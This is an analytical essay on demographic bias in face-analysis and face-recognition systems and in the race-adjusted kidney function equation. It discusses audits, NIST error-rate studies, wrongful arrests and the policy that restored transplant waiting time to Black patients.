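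*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) found that the gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM's gap had halved, to 16.7. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so none of the three companies had narrowed its gap by doing worse on other groups. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

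At least two companies largely fixed their programs' failures on dark-skinned women within seven months of hearing about them. That speed matters to the argument about defaults because it shows that the cause, whatever it was, could be largely removed, whereas oximeter makers can point to the way melanin absorbs red light. It is less clear that the bad publicity caused the repair, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and their programs might have been improving as well. A company could also have tuned its program to the politicians in the test set, since the paper contained enough information to rebuild the set even though the researchers had not given anyone the portraits. *Actionable Auditing, Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) acknowledges that possibility and calls for tests on a separate balanced set.

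They also dropped a portrait from the calculation when a program found no face in it, so the fault that had led Buolamwini to wear the white mask would not have counted as an error.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition program to police forces, publicly disputed the re-audit. In January 2019, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that their results did not measure the accuracy of facial recognition, which matches identities. He added that they had used an outdated version of Rekognition and ignored the confidence levels Amazon recommends. He also said the company's own test of a newer version had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

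Buolamwini replied that Amazon also sold facial analysis, so errors in it mattered in their own right, and that customers might still be using the older version. She urged the company to submit its programs to outside tests such as NIST's. That spring, more than two dozen AI researchers signed a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

Amazon was right that gender classification and face recognition are different tasks. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) also treats them as separate lines of research, and a wrong gender label does not by itself lead to a wrongful arrest. The 31 percent error rate for gender therefore can't be used as a rate of mistaken identity. But it reflected poorly on Amazon's testing, and a police force that learned of it had good reason to ask for face recognition results by group.

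The dispute over confidence levels is less favorable to the companies. IBM had claimed an error rate of 3.46 percent on darker-skinned women for its new version, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. The figures differed because IBM counted only answers in which the program's confidence exceeded 99 percent. Suppose a program labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If it is highly confident about only 58 of them, and 2 of those labels are wrong, the error rate falls to 3.4 percent, but 42 women have no answer. In the original audit, IBM's program had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so a strict cutoff would have left them without an answer most often. A passport gate likewise looks more reliable when the count leaves out the people it could not enroll.

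### What "darker" stands for

The portraits from the European parliaments also tended to be sharper than the African ones, with less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where one parliament had members of many skin types and consistent pictures. Microsoft's program got 23.8 percent of the darker women there wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else, and the other two programs also did worst on darker women. Image quality therefore can't explain most of the gap, though the comparison is imprecise because it includes only 27 lighter-skinned women. A program with a true error rate of 5 percent would get all 27 right about a quarter of the time.

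The South African data alone could not separate the effect of skin color from that of the features that go with it. About 97 percent of the darker-skinned people in the full benchmark were members of African parliaments, so they also differed from the lighter-skinned people in facial features, hair and dress. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested skin color separately by digitally lightening or darkening the skin in pictures of faces, keeping everything else the same, and running the pictures through an open-source gender classifier. The change of color hardly affected the classifier's answers.

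Buolamwini and Gebru had allowed for this, suggesting that dark skin might be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. A program that has learned to associate short hair with men will misclassify many short-haired women of any skin color. This is still a default in Browne's sense, but one that concerns femininity as much as skin color.

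The recoloring experiment did not reproduce the loss of detail that comes with underexposure, so it does not rule out cameras as a cause. It also did not use the commercial programs. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tests commercial services on the earlier step of finding a face, using pictures with added flaws. The error was 9.7 percent for darker skin and 8.5 percent for lighter skin, and dim light made it worse for both. The difference is real but modest compared with the gaps measured in 2017.

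### Measuring skin more finely

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale as an alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale, and Google has adopted Monk's scale for research on bias. It separates darker shades that the Fitzpatrick scale groups together, and it describes how skin looks instead of how it reacts to the sun.

Even a ten-step scale measures only how light or dark skin is. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) added a second measurement, hue, which runs from red to yellow. People with equally light skin can differ in hue, and they found biases in datasets and programs that the light-to-dark scale had missed. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) samples color from all the visible skin in a picture and records its lightness and hue as continuous values instead of fixed steps.

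A skin-tone scale with more steps does not guarantee more accurate labels. When Sony AI asked people to choose their own skin tone in a photograph from six options, their answers matched those of Sony's checkers only about half the time, compared with about 95 percent for beards and mustaches. *Gender Shades* combined skin types I–III and IV–VI into two groups, partly to reduce the effect of such mistakes. Someone labeled II instead of I stays in the same group, but someone on the border between III and IV can still be put in the wrong one.

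### Sony's consent-based dataset

Those labels belong to the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues introduced in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025). They wanted to fix the use of people's images without consent, a problem that *Gender Shades* had indirectly made worse. IBM responded to that audit by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs' owners had allowed others to reuse them but had never agreed to face recognition research. Of 27 earlier datasets that Xiang and colleagues reviewed, only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven had withdrawn them.

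FHIBE has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people in 81 countries and territories, with nearly 45 percent of the pictures from Africa. Participants agreed to the use of their pictures, reported their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone, and can withdraw at any time without returning their payment. The median payment was twelve times the local minimum wage. The high pay also attracted fraud, and the team removed 3,848 pictures that seemed to show someone other than the person who submitted them. The removed pictures more often showed older and lighter-skinned people, who were harder to recruit or lived where wages were higher.

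The published scores are for established programs, several more than five years old, not for the leading models of 2026. The table shows four of them by Fitzpatrick type. For finding faces, the score measures how closely the program's box fits each face. For matching, it is the share of same-person pairs that the program accepts when its threshold is set so that it also accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

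| Program and task | VI (darkest) | V | IV | III | II | I (lightest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN, finding faces | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RetinaFace, finding faces | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ArcFace, matching | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CurricularFace, matching | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

MTCNN roughly fits the pattern suggested by Buolamwini's mask, with worse detection of darker-skinned faces, while RetinaFace shows no pattern. The matching programs appear to do worse on the lightest skin, but the results for that group come from just 69 people, and Xiang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each skin type. Police forces and airports normally use one threshold for everybody, so these scores can't be used to tell who would face more false matches in practice.

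Across all the tasks Xiang and colleagues tested, younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry appeared more often in the groups that programs served best. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often in the groups served worst. There were many exceptions. When the task was to spot a whole person in a picture, programs scored higher on people with darker skin in tests using FHIBE, but higher on people with lighter skin in tests using an older dataset. For one program, the researchers traced the difference largely to how much of the body was visible, and the difference disappeared when they looked only at people in full view.

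The FHIBE team also found that CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, treated men as the default, much as listeners do with a generic masculine noun. When asked to choose among descriptions such as "a photo of a female person" and "a photo of a person", CLIP chose one without gender for 69 percent of people who use "he" and 38 percent of those who use "she".

### Whether balanced data closes the gap

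After the audit, IBM and Microsoft attributed their improvements largely to broader training data. Their explanation fits the results, but neither company published enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of the new pictures from the effect of other changes.

Experiments in which researchers control the data support a more cautious conclusion. The Pew Research Center trained several gender classifiers on equal numbers of women and men, and every one was still somewhat more accurate on one gender, according to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) describes a classifier trained on data balanced by race, gender and age. Its average accuracy on an outside test was an encouraging 94.4 percent, but an average can hide large differences between groups. Microsoft's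 program had scored nearly as high in 2017 while misclassifying a fifth of darker-skinned women.

A training set with equal numbers of each group can still leave a gap in accuracy because the groups may not be equally easy to classify. For example, a training set might have 10,000 lighter-skinned women, 10,000 darker-skinned women and the same numbers of men. If 95 percent of the men, 10 percent of the lighter-skinned women and 60 percent of the darker-skinned women have short hair, then 19,000 of the 26,000 short-haired people are men. Short hair is therefore still a useful sign of a man, and a program that relies on it will still make most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women.

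An unbalanced dataset doesn't always produce a gap, either. About 84 percent of the faces with skin type labels in WIDER FACE are types I to III, almost the same share as in Adience. Yet RetinaFace, a program trained on WIDER FACE, detected dark-skinned and light-skinned faces in FHIBE equally well. Perhaps detecting a face is easier than judging its gender, or WIDER FACE was large enough to include plenty of dark-skinned faces even as a minority. The makeup of a dataset is a reason to test a program by group, but it cannot replace the test.

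Detailed labels can help researchers find a cheaper fix than balancing the dataset. Xiang and colleagues found that face matching worked less well for people who use the pronoun "she", and traced this to how much their hairstyles varied between pictures. They suggest making the program more robust to changes in hairstyle instead of gathering more faces from a group that already has reason to fear surveillance. Collecting pictures with consent is also expensive. Sony paid about $10.75 for each picture, excluding about $450,000 in fixed costs. At that rate, a training set of a million faces would cost nearly $11 million.

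## Errors in face recognition and whose faces count as typical

Police forces and airports apply one face-matching threshold to everyone, so people whose faces the program scores as more similar get more false matches. *Gender Shades* could not measure this problem because it tested gender labels.

### One threshold, different error rates

Face recognition programs perform two kinds of matching. In one-to-one matching, the program checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it compares the face in front of it with a stored template of its owner's face. In one-to-many matching, the program compares one picture with every face in a gallery, such as a database of mugshots, and returns the most similar faces.

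How serious an error is depends on what the system is used for. A phone that fails to recognize its owner delays her by a few seconds. When police search for a suspect, a missed match benefits the suspect, while a false match can send officers to an innocent person's home.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and a program scores every pair of Black faces 0.05 higher than a comparable pair of white faces. Two Black strangers who would have scored 0.77 now score 0.82, and the program takes them for one person. But a Black traveler with an old passport photograph, who would have scored 0.76, now scores 0.81 and gets through the gate. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that the Florida Institute of Technology and its collaborators found this pattern when they ran four programs on American mugshots. African Americans had more false matches than white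 people and fewer false non-matches. Saying that a program "works worse" on Black faces is therefore too vague, because it can make one kind of error more often and the other less.

Small differences in the false match rate become large ones in a big gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that if a program compares a picture with *N* faces separately, and each comparison has a chance *f* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. At the chosen threshold, the program confuses two white strangers once in 10 million comparisons and two Black strangers once in a million. If a gallery held one million faces, all from the same group as the person in the picture, a search for someone who isn't in it would produce at least one false match 9.5 percent of the time for a white man and 63 percent of the time for a Black man.

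Real galleries are mixed, and programs seldom confuse people from different groups. In NIST's tests, such mistakes were generally at least ten times rarer than mistakes within a group. If we ignore them, the chance of a false match in a gallery of 700,000 white and 300,000 Black people falls to 7 percent for a white person and 26 percent for a Black person. If heavier policing of Black neighborhoods made a gallery of the same size half Black, the chances would be 5 percent and 39 percent. The police would have changed the error rates by deciding whom to arrest and photograph, even though the software stayed the same.

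The way a developer pairs strangers in a test also affects how safe a program looks. Grother and colleagues cite a government study of a leading commercial program in which strangers of the same age, sex and race produced false matches about a hundred times as often as strangers paired at random. A company that tests random pairs can truthfully report a very low false match rate, but an impostor will probably borrow the passport of somebody who looks like him.

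### The 2019 study

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests programs that companies and universities submit. For their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from American mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

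False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people born in East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. With American mugshots, they were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. The programs were best at telling middle-aged white men apart, so a description of the standard face should include age and sex as well as race.

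False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor below 3, and the groups ranked differently. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. In the lower-quality pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Benjamin's account implies that people who aren't white will have more false matches where a machine looks for suspects and more false non-matches where it provides a service. The study supports the first prediction for most of the programs. It supports the second for Black people only where the photographs were poor, but Asian and Native American people had more false non-matches than white people even in the good-quality mugshots.

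People on both sides of the debate over bias cited the study as support. Buolamwini called it a "comprehensive rebuttal" of researchers and vendors who had said that bias was no longer a problem, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, stressed in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that some highly accurate one-to-many programs had differences in false matches between demographic groups that were too small to detect, and that most programs missed Black men less often than white men.

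Both readings are accurate but incomplete, because most programs had the fault and a few did not. Grother and colleagues name Idemia, NEC, Toshiba and several other developers whose one-to-many programs had stable false match rates. Unlike a phone, a search program can compare one face's scores across a whole gallery. If a woman's picture gets fairly high scores against thousands of people, the program could discount all those scores before deciding whether any is a match. Whatever method each company used, the results suggest that no group's faces are inherently too alike for a machine to distinguish. They do not show which programs police forces had bought.

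The researchers made no attempt to explain the differences. They did not train any programs, and they did not measure anyone's skin tone.

### The figures for leading programs now

Face recognition programs have become much more accurate since 2019, but many still make errors far more often for some groups than for others. One program discussed in the NIST guide, updated in December 2025, raises false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women, and about 19 times as often for West African women, as for Eastern European women. For another program, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

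The first comparison needs adjusting because NIST's test gallery contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and people in larger groups have more chances of a false match. Dividing by the relative size of each group lowers the 200 to about 60 and raises the 19 to about 50. This adjustment is approximate because some people have several pictures in the gallery, but it suggests that the program is almost as bad at telling West African women apart as it is with East Asian women.

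In June 2026 Grother presented one-to-one results for a 2023 program from the Slovak company Innovatrics. The comparisons were deliberately hard, as each paired two people of the same sex, age group and country. At a single threshold, the program mistook one Nigerian woman over 65 for another in about 1 comparison in 72, and one Kenyan woman aged 20 or under for another in about 1 in 200. The rate for the older Nigerian women was more than 200 times the rate for young Polish men.

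Defenders of the technology answer that even the larger rates are small. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that false positive rates are often more than 100 times as high for the worst-served group as for the best-served, but that the absolute differences are often below one percentage point. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, an industry body, gives an example with smaller gaps. One program's false match rate is 0.025 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for Black women, or 2.5 and 10 times the rate for white men.

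A false match rate of one in a thousand is low enough for a phone or a passport gate, because an impostor would first have to get hold of the phone or passport. It is too high for a search. At the same threshold, comparing a picture of a Black woman with a million other Black women would produce about 1,000 false matches, and comparing a picture of a white man with a million other white men would produce about 100. No operator would accept either number, so the threshold would have to be much higher. Raising it can cut both numbers drastically and still leave one several times the other.

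A face recognition system can be accurate overall and still have a high error rate for the worst-served group. According to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*, the American company Paravision compared itself in June 2024 with the 25 most accurate vendors in NIST's one-to-one test. It reported that the next best vendor's highest false match rate for any group was more than five times Paravision's. Paravision had an obvious interest in publicizing this measure, but the measure is still more useful to a buyer than an average.

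### Programs made in China

In the 2019 study, several programs developed in China did not have a raised false match rate for East Asian faces, and some had a lower rate for them than for white faces. This result tests the thesis about whiteness better than any of the rates for American and European programs. In 2022 NIST again reported that some Chinese programs had higher false match rates in Europe.

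The reversal is easy to see in Grother's 2026 talk, which has the same kind of chart for the Innovatrics program and for one that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. The table gives rounded numbers of false matches per million comparisons between two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country.

| Program | Poland | China | Mexico | India | Nigeria | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
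| Innovatrics (Slovakia) | 51 | 410 | 390 | 330 | 360 | 360 |
| CloudWalk (China) | 170 | 13 | 170 | 280 | 250 | 280 |

The Slovak program produced eight times as many false matches for Chinese men as for Polish men. The Chinese program produced 13 times as many for Polish men as for Chinese men. If developers everywhere took white faces as the standard, Polish men should have had the lowest false match rate with both programs.

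The simplest explanation is that each company trained its program mostly on faces it could easily get locally. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a stand-in for the racial makeup of its training data. They note that researchers had seen the importance of location in 2011, when P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that Western programs recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, while East Asian programs did the reverse. The evidence is indirect, because NIST tests finished programs without seeing their training data, and not every Chinese program had the advantage on East Asian faces. Still, a default to the developer's local majority fits these results much better than a worldwide default to whiteness.

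Defenders of the critique can reply that they never claimed whiteness is the default worldwide. Benjamin's first premise is about American life, and Dyer wrote about Western images. On this view, developers everywhere treat the people around them as typical of everyone, and in the West those people are mostly white. The reply is reasonable, but it gives "whiteness" a smaller part in the explanation, because the word then only identifies who benefits in one region from a habit that can be explained without reference to race.

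A better reply is that both programs have high error rates for Nigerians and Kenyans, so a bank in Lagos that buys either one gets a standard suited to another population. The standard is local to the developer, and which countries have companies that can develop and export such software depends on wealth and power. Critics of technology can fairly say that they were always writing about this. But that power is now partly Chinese, and the CloudWalk program was not much better with Polish men than with Nigerian men.

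An American company also can't use population size as a full excuse. More than 40 million Black people live in the United States, enough to train a program on. Being a minority explains why a carelessly collected dataset would contain fewer of them, but not why a company would leave it that way after testing. To tell whether population size or social status better explains the errors, researchers would need a program from a country where the historically dominant group is not the majority. If South Africans trained a program on pictures collected at home, status would be the better explanation if it worked best on white South Africans, and population size would be if it worked best on Black South Africans.

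### The other-race effect and the camera

People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In 2001 Christian Meissner and John Brigham combined the results of 39 articles with nearly 5,000 participants. Participants were 1.4 times as likely to recognize a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for a familiar one if it was of another race. Experience seems to matter more than ancestry. Korean-born adults who had been adopted by French families as children recognized white faces better than Asian ones, as other French people did.

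The other-race effect offers a rival explanation for the machines' errors. Anyone who learns from a limited set of faces gets better at telling those faces apart, and the same may be true of a program, whoever wrote it. But a company, unlike a child, chooses the faces its program learns from and can get more. The effect therefore helps explain the errors a program makes after training on an unbalanced dataset, but not why the developer used one.

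The effect also weakens a common safeguard, having a person check the program's suggestions. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy depends partly on how their own race and sex compare with those of the people in the photographs. A white officer may be least reliable when checking possible matches for a Black suspect, and many programs are also least reliable on Black faces.

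NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that underexposing dark skin or overexposing pale skin raises the rate of false non-matches. This probably accounts for part of the contrast in 2019, when Black people had few false non-matches in mugshots taken with standardized equipment, while people born in Africa had more in hurried border photos. But exposure can't be the main reason for the false matches, because the differences between groups persist in excellent portraits. NIST suggests that having too few of a group's faces in the training data can cause these differences.

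Low resolution can add to the problem. Grother showed that a picture of 32 by 24 pixels can score as highly similar to a photo of a different person. Police often search with stills from security cameras, so poor pictures may produce false matches for people of any race.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in January 2020 for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search using a still from the security video had returned an old driver's license photograph of Williams. A security contractor who had watched the video but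 not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs.

The unequal false match rates in NIST's tests do not directly explain an arrest like this. As Grother and colleagues point out, investigators often search without a threshold, and the program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, every candidate is innocent, regardless of race. The algorithm can still do harm by ranking the wrong person highly, but the police decide whether to treat a candidate as a suspect.

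Police usually follow a search by showing a witness a photo lineup, which is a poor check. The program has just searched a huge gallery for the person who looks most like the culprit, so a witness may well choose that person even if he is innocent. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024, it paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a search result alone, or on a lineup that directly followed one.

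In 2023, before that settlement, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman, for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man about eight inches taller than the suspect a witness had described. The software suggested the wrong person in both cases, but anyone could have caught the mistake by comparing the suspect's description with the person under arrest.

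Most of the people wrongly arrested in the known cases are Black. Higher false match rates for Black faces could explain this, but so could a gallery in which Black people are overrepresented, or police running more searches for Black suspects. Nine cases are too few to tell these causes apart. Nobody knows how many searches police have run, and some wrongful arrests have probably never become public.

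Error rates matter more directly when software raises an alarm by itself. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and in 2023 they barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Both the software's errors and the company's conduct did harm, since Rite Aid chose to act on the alerts, and its staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl.

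### The British police search tool

British police use a program from the German company Cognitec to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, published a test of the program by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. At one of the lower match threshold settings, searches for people who weren't in the database produced false matches for 0.04 percent of white people, 4.0 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. The rate was 0.4 percent for Black men and 9.9 percent for Black women.

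The software's error rate for Black people as a group was more than 130 times the rate for white people, mostly because of errors on Black women. The combined figure therefore greatly overstates the risk to Black men and understates the risk to Black women. Buolamwini and Gebru had found the same kind of concentration in programs that labeled gender.

Police leaders learned of the bias in 2024 and ordered a higher threshold to reduce it, according to documents obtained by Liberty Investigates and reported in *The Guardian*. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the order the following month.

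Fewer leads can mean that more crimes go unsolved, including crimes against Black people, and officers are supposed to check each result before acting on it. But after 2024 the police could no longer say that they had overlooked the problem, because they had chosen a setting that produced more leads over one that reduced the problem. Benjamin's argument about responsibility applies more clearly to that decision than to the program's original training, about which little is public.

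When the Home Office published the results, it said it had bought a replacement program that independent testers had found could run without statistically significant bias. It said trials would begin in early 2026. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live face recognition from 10 to 50. These vans use a different system, which compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers when a match score exceeds the threshold. Two people passing the same van can therefore face different risks of a false alarm, depending on the program, the threshold and who is on the list.

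## White patients as the reference group in medical formulas

Some medical formulas use the patient's race to calculate a result, whereas race can affect the results of face-matching programs only indirectly, because they take only pictures as input. These formulas usually come from regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several other quantities at once.

To include race in a formula, a statistician has to represent it with numbers. Suppose the average result on a blood test is 100 for white patients, 90 for Black patients and 95 for Asian patients, and a model represents each group's average as *a* + *b*, where *a* is shared and each group has its own coefficient *b*. With three averages and four unknowns, infinitely many combinations fit. Statisticians usually set one group's *b* to zero, which makes that group the reference group. If white patients are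 the reference group, *a* is 100 and the coefficients are −10 for Black patients and −5 for Asian patients. Using Black patients instead makes *a* 90 and the coefficients +10 for white patients and +5 for Asian patients, but the three averages stay the same.

In recent issues of two leading journals of sociology and population research, Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, found 132 tables that used race in the United States as a predictor. The reference group included white people in 92 percent of the tables, and only about half of the tables named the reference group. Johfre and Freese accept that the choice does not alter the results, but they argue that it encourages readers to see white people as normal and others as deviations. Their count can't test that effect, and the evidence they cite for it is about gender. Reading that "girls are as good as boys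 at math" strengthened the stereotype that boys are better at it, because the sentence makes boys the standard.

In more complicated models, the choice of reference group can also affect the numbers. In *Regression with race-modifiers*, Kowal analyzed how the reading scores of 27,638 fourth graders in North Carolina varied with the racial isolation of their neighborhoods. A model with one effect for all children estimated the effect of racial isolation at −0.042. When Kowal let the effect differ by race and used white children as the reference, the coefficient labeled "racial isolation" was only −0.013, because it now gave the effect for white children. The effect for Black children was −0.070, but a reader has to add two coefficients to find it.

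Statisticians also often shrink coefficients toward zero to make estimates more stable. When each coefficient measures a group's difference from white children, shrinking it pulls that group's estimate toward the estimate for white children. Halving the difference here would change the estimate for Black children from −0.070 to about −0.04. Kowal's alternative is to measure each group's difference from an average weighted by group size.

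### One blood test, two results

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate, roughly the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Because measuring this rate directly requires injecting a substance and tracking how fast the body clears it, laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate, called the eGFR, is given in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size.

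For many years, American laboratories used an equation published in 2009 by a research group called CKD-EPI. *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* gives it in full. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine of 3.6. Dividing that by 0.9 gives 4, and 4^−1.209 is 0.187. The age term is 0.704. Multiplying 141 by 0.187 and 0.704 gives 18.6, which is his result if he is white. If he is Black, the last step raises it to 21.5.

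In the United States, a patient can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant once his eGFR falls to 20. A 50-year-old white man reaches that threshold when his creatinine is about 3.4, but with the multiplier, a Black man of the same age doesn't reach it until his creatinine is about 3.8. The length of the delay depends on how fast his kidneys are failing. A Black patient whose eGFR would be 20 without the multiplier gets 23.2 with it. If his reported eGFR drops by three points a year, he starts about a year late, and if it drops by six, about half a year late. Docwire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports an estimated median delay of half a year, based on patients' actual rates of decline. Waiting time largely determines who is offered the next kidney, so the delay keeps Black patients behind those who started earlier.

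### Where the multiplier came from

The equation's developers took Black patients into account, whereas the maker of a soap dispenser may have overlooked Black users. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, they pooled ten studies with more than 8,000 participants whose filtration had been measured directly, and used regression to find which variables helped predict it. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had higher measured filtration on average, and the multiplier of 1.159 represents that difference.

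Making Black patients the reference group would not have changed the results. The equation would have started from 163 instead of 141 and multiplied everyone else's result by 0.863, and the two men would still have got 21.5 and 18.6. The important assumption was that an average difference in the study applied to every person whom a clinic recorded as Black. For a man with one Black and one white parent, the race chosen on a form could decide whether he qualified for waiting time.

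The reference group also included patients who were neither white nor Black. Laboratories printed one value for Black patients and another for "everyone else", as the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella told HCPLive (2026). But the second value did not fit everyone in that group. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary data in which the 2009 equation significantly overestimated Indian patients' kidney function, and researchers made a separate version for Asian populations. "Everyone else" is close to the unmarked category that Dyer described. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review, the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the Black value because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. This default may suit most European patients while giving Black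 patients an estimate chosen for the majority.

### What removing race changed

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the multiplier. After ten months of work, it recommended that all American laboratories immediately switch to a new CKD-EPI equation that does not include race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists what the task force weighed, including accuracy, the consequences for care and the practicality of each option.

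The researchers did more than delete the multiplier. They fitted the equation again without race, so the other numbers moved slightly as well. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 it became

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

The new result for a 50-year-old man lies between his two old ones.

| Creatinine | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 27.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
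| 3.45 | 19.5 | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| 3.6 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

At a creatinine level of 3.6, the new equation lets the Black man start accumulating waiting time for a transplant. At 3.45, a white man who qualified under the old equation no longer does. At 2.6, the Black man's estimate drops below 30, where doctors generally stop prescribing metformin, a common diabetes drug. If his kidneys really filter 32 milliliters a minute, he may lose the drug because of an inaccurate estimate.

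Critics of the change have a real objection, because the 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and slightly overestimate it in others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies of how removing race affects accuracy. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, found that it assigned patients to stages of kidney disease about as accurately as the old one, though modest bias remained. Hsu and colleagues found larger bias and poorer accuracy when they left race out of equations based on creatinine, even after allowing for other influences on creatinine levels.

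Both groups pointed to cystatin C as a solution. This blood protein also indicates how well the kidneys are filtering, and estimates based on it are about equally accurate across races without a race term. Equations that combine cystatin C with creatinine are even more accurate, according to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*. As with pulse oximeters, improving the measurement removes more of the error than changing the baseline.

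Until such tests are routine, somebody has to decide which errors are worse. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can cause needless worry about kidney disease or lead a doctor to withhold a drug. The 2021 equation spreads the error across both groups, and its supporters have good reason to prefer that to telling Black patients with failing kidneys that they are too healthy for the transplant list. Those reasons don't show that the race term had no statistical basis.

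### Giving back waiting time

In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations. This change did not help Black patients already on the list. From January 5, 2023, the network required transplant programs to look for old laboratory results that were above 20 with the race term but at or below 20 without it. If a program found one, the network moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that test. Programs had until January 3, 2024 to submit corrections for patients already waiting, according to SRTR, the registry that tracks transplant results.

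In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the policy's results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). More than 21,000 Black candidates got waiting time back, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The usual wait is three to five years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Of the candidates who got time back, 7,484 received a kidney during the study period. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the policy began, then leveled off.

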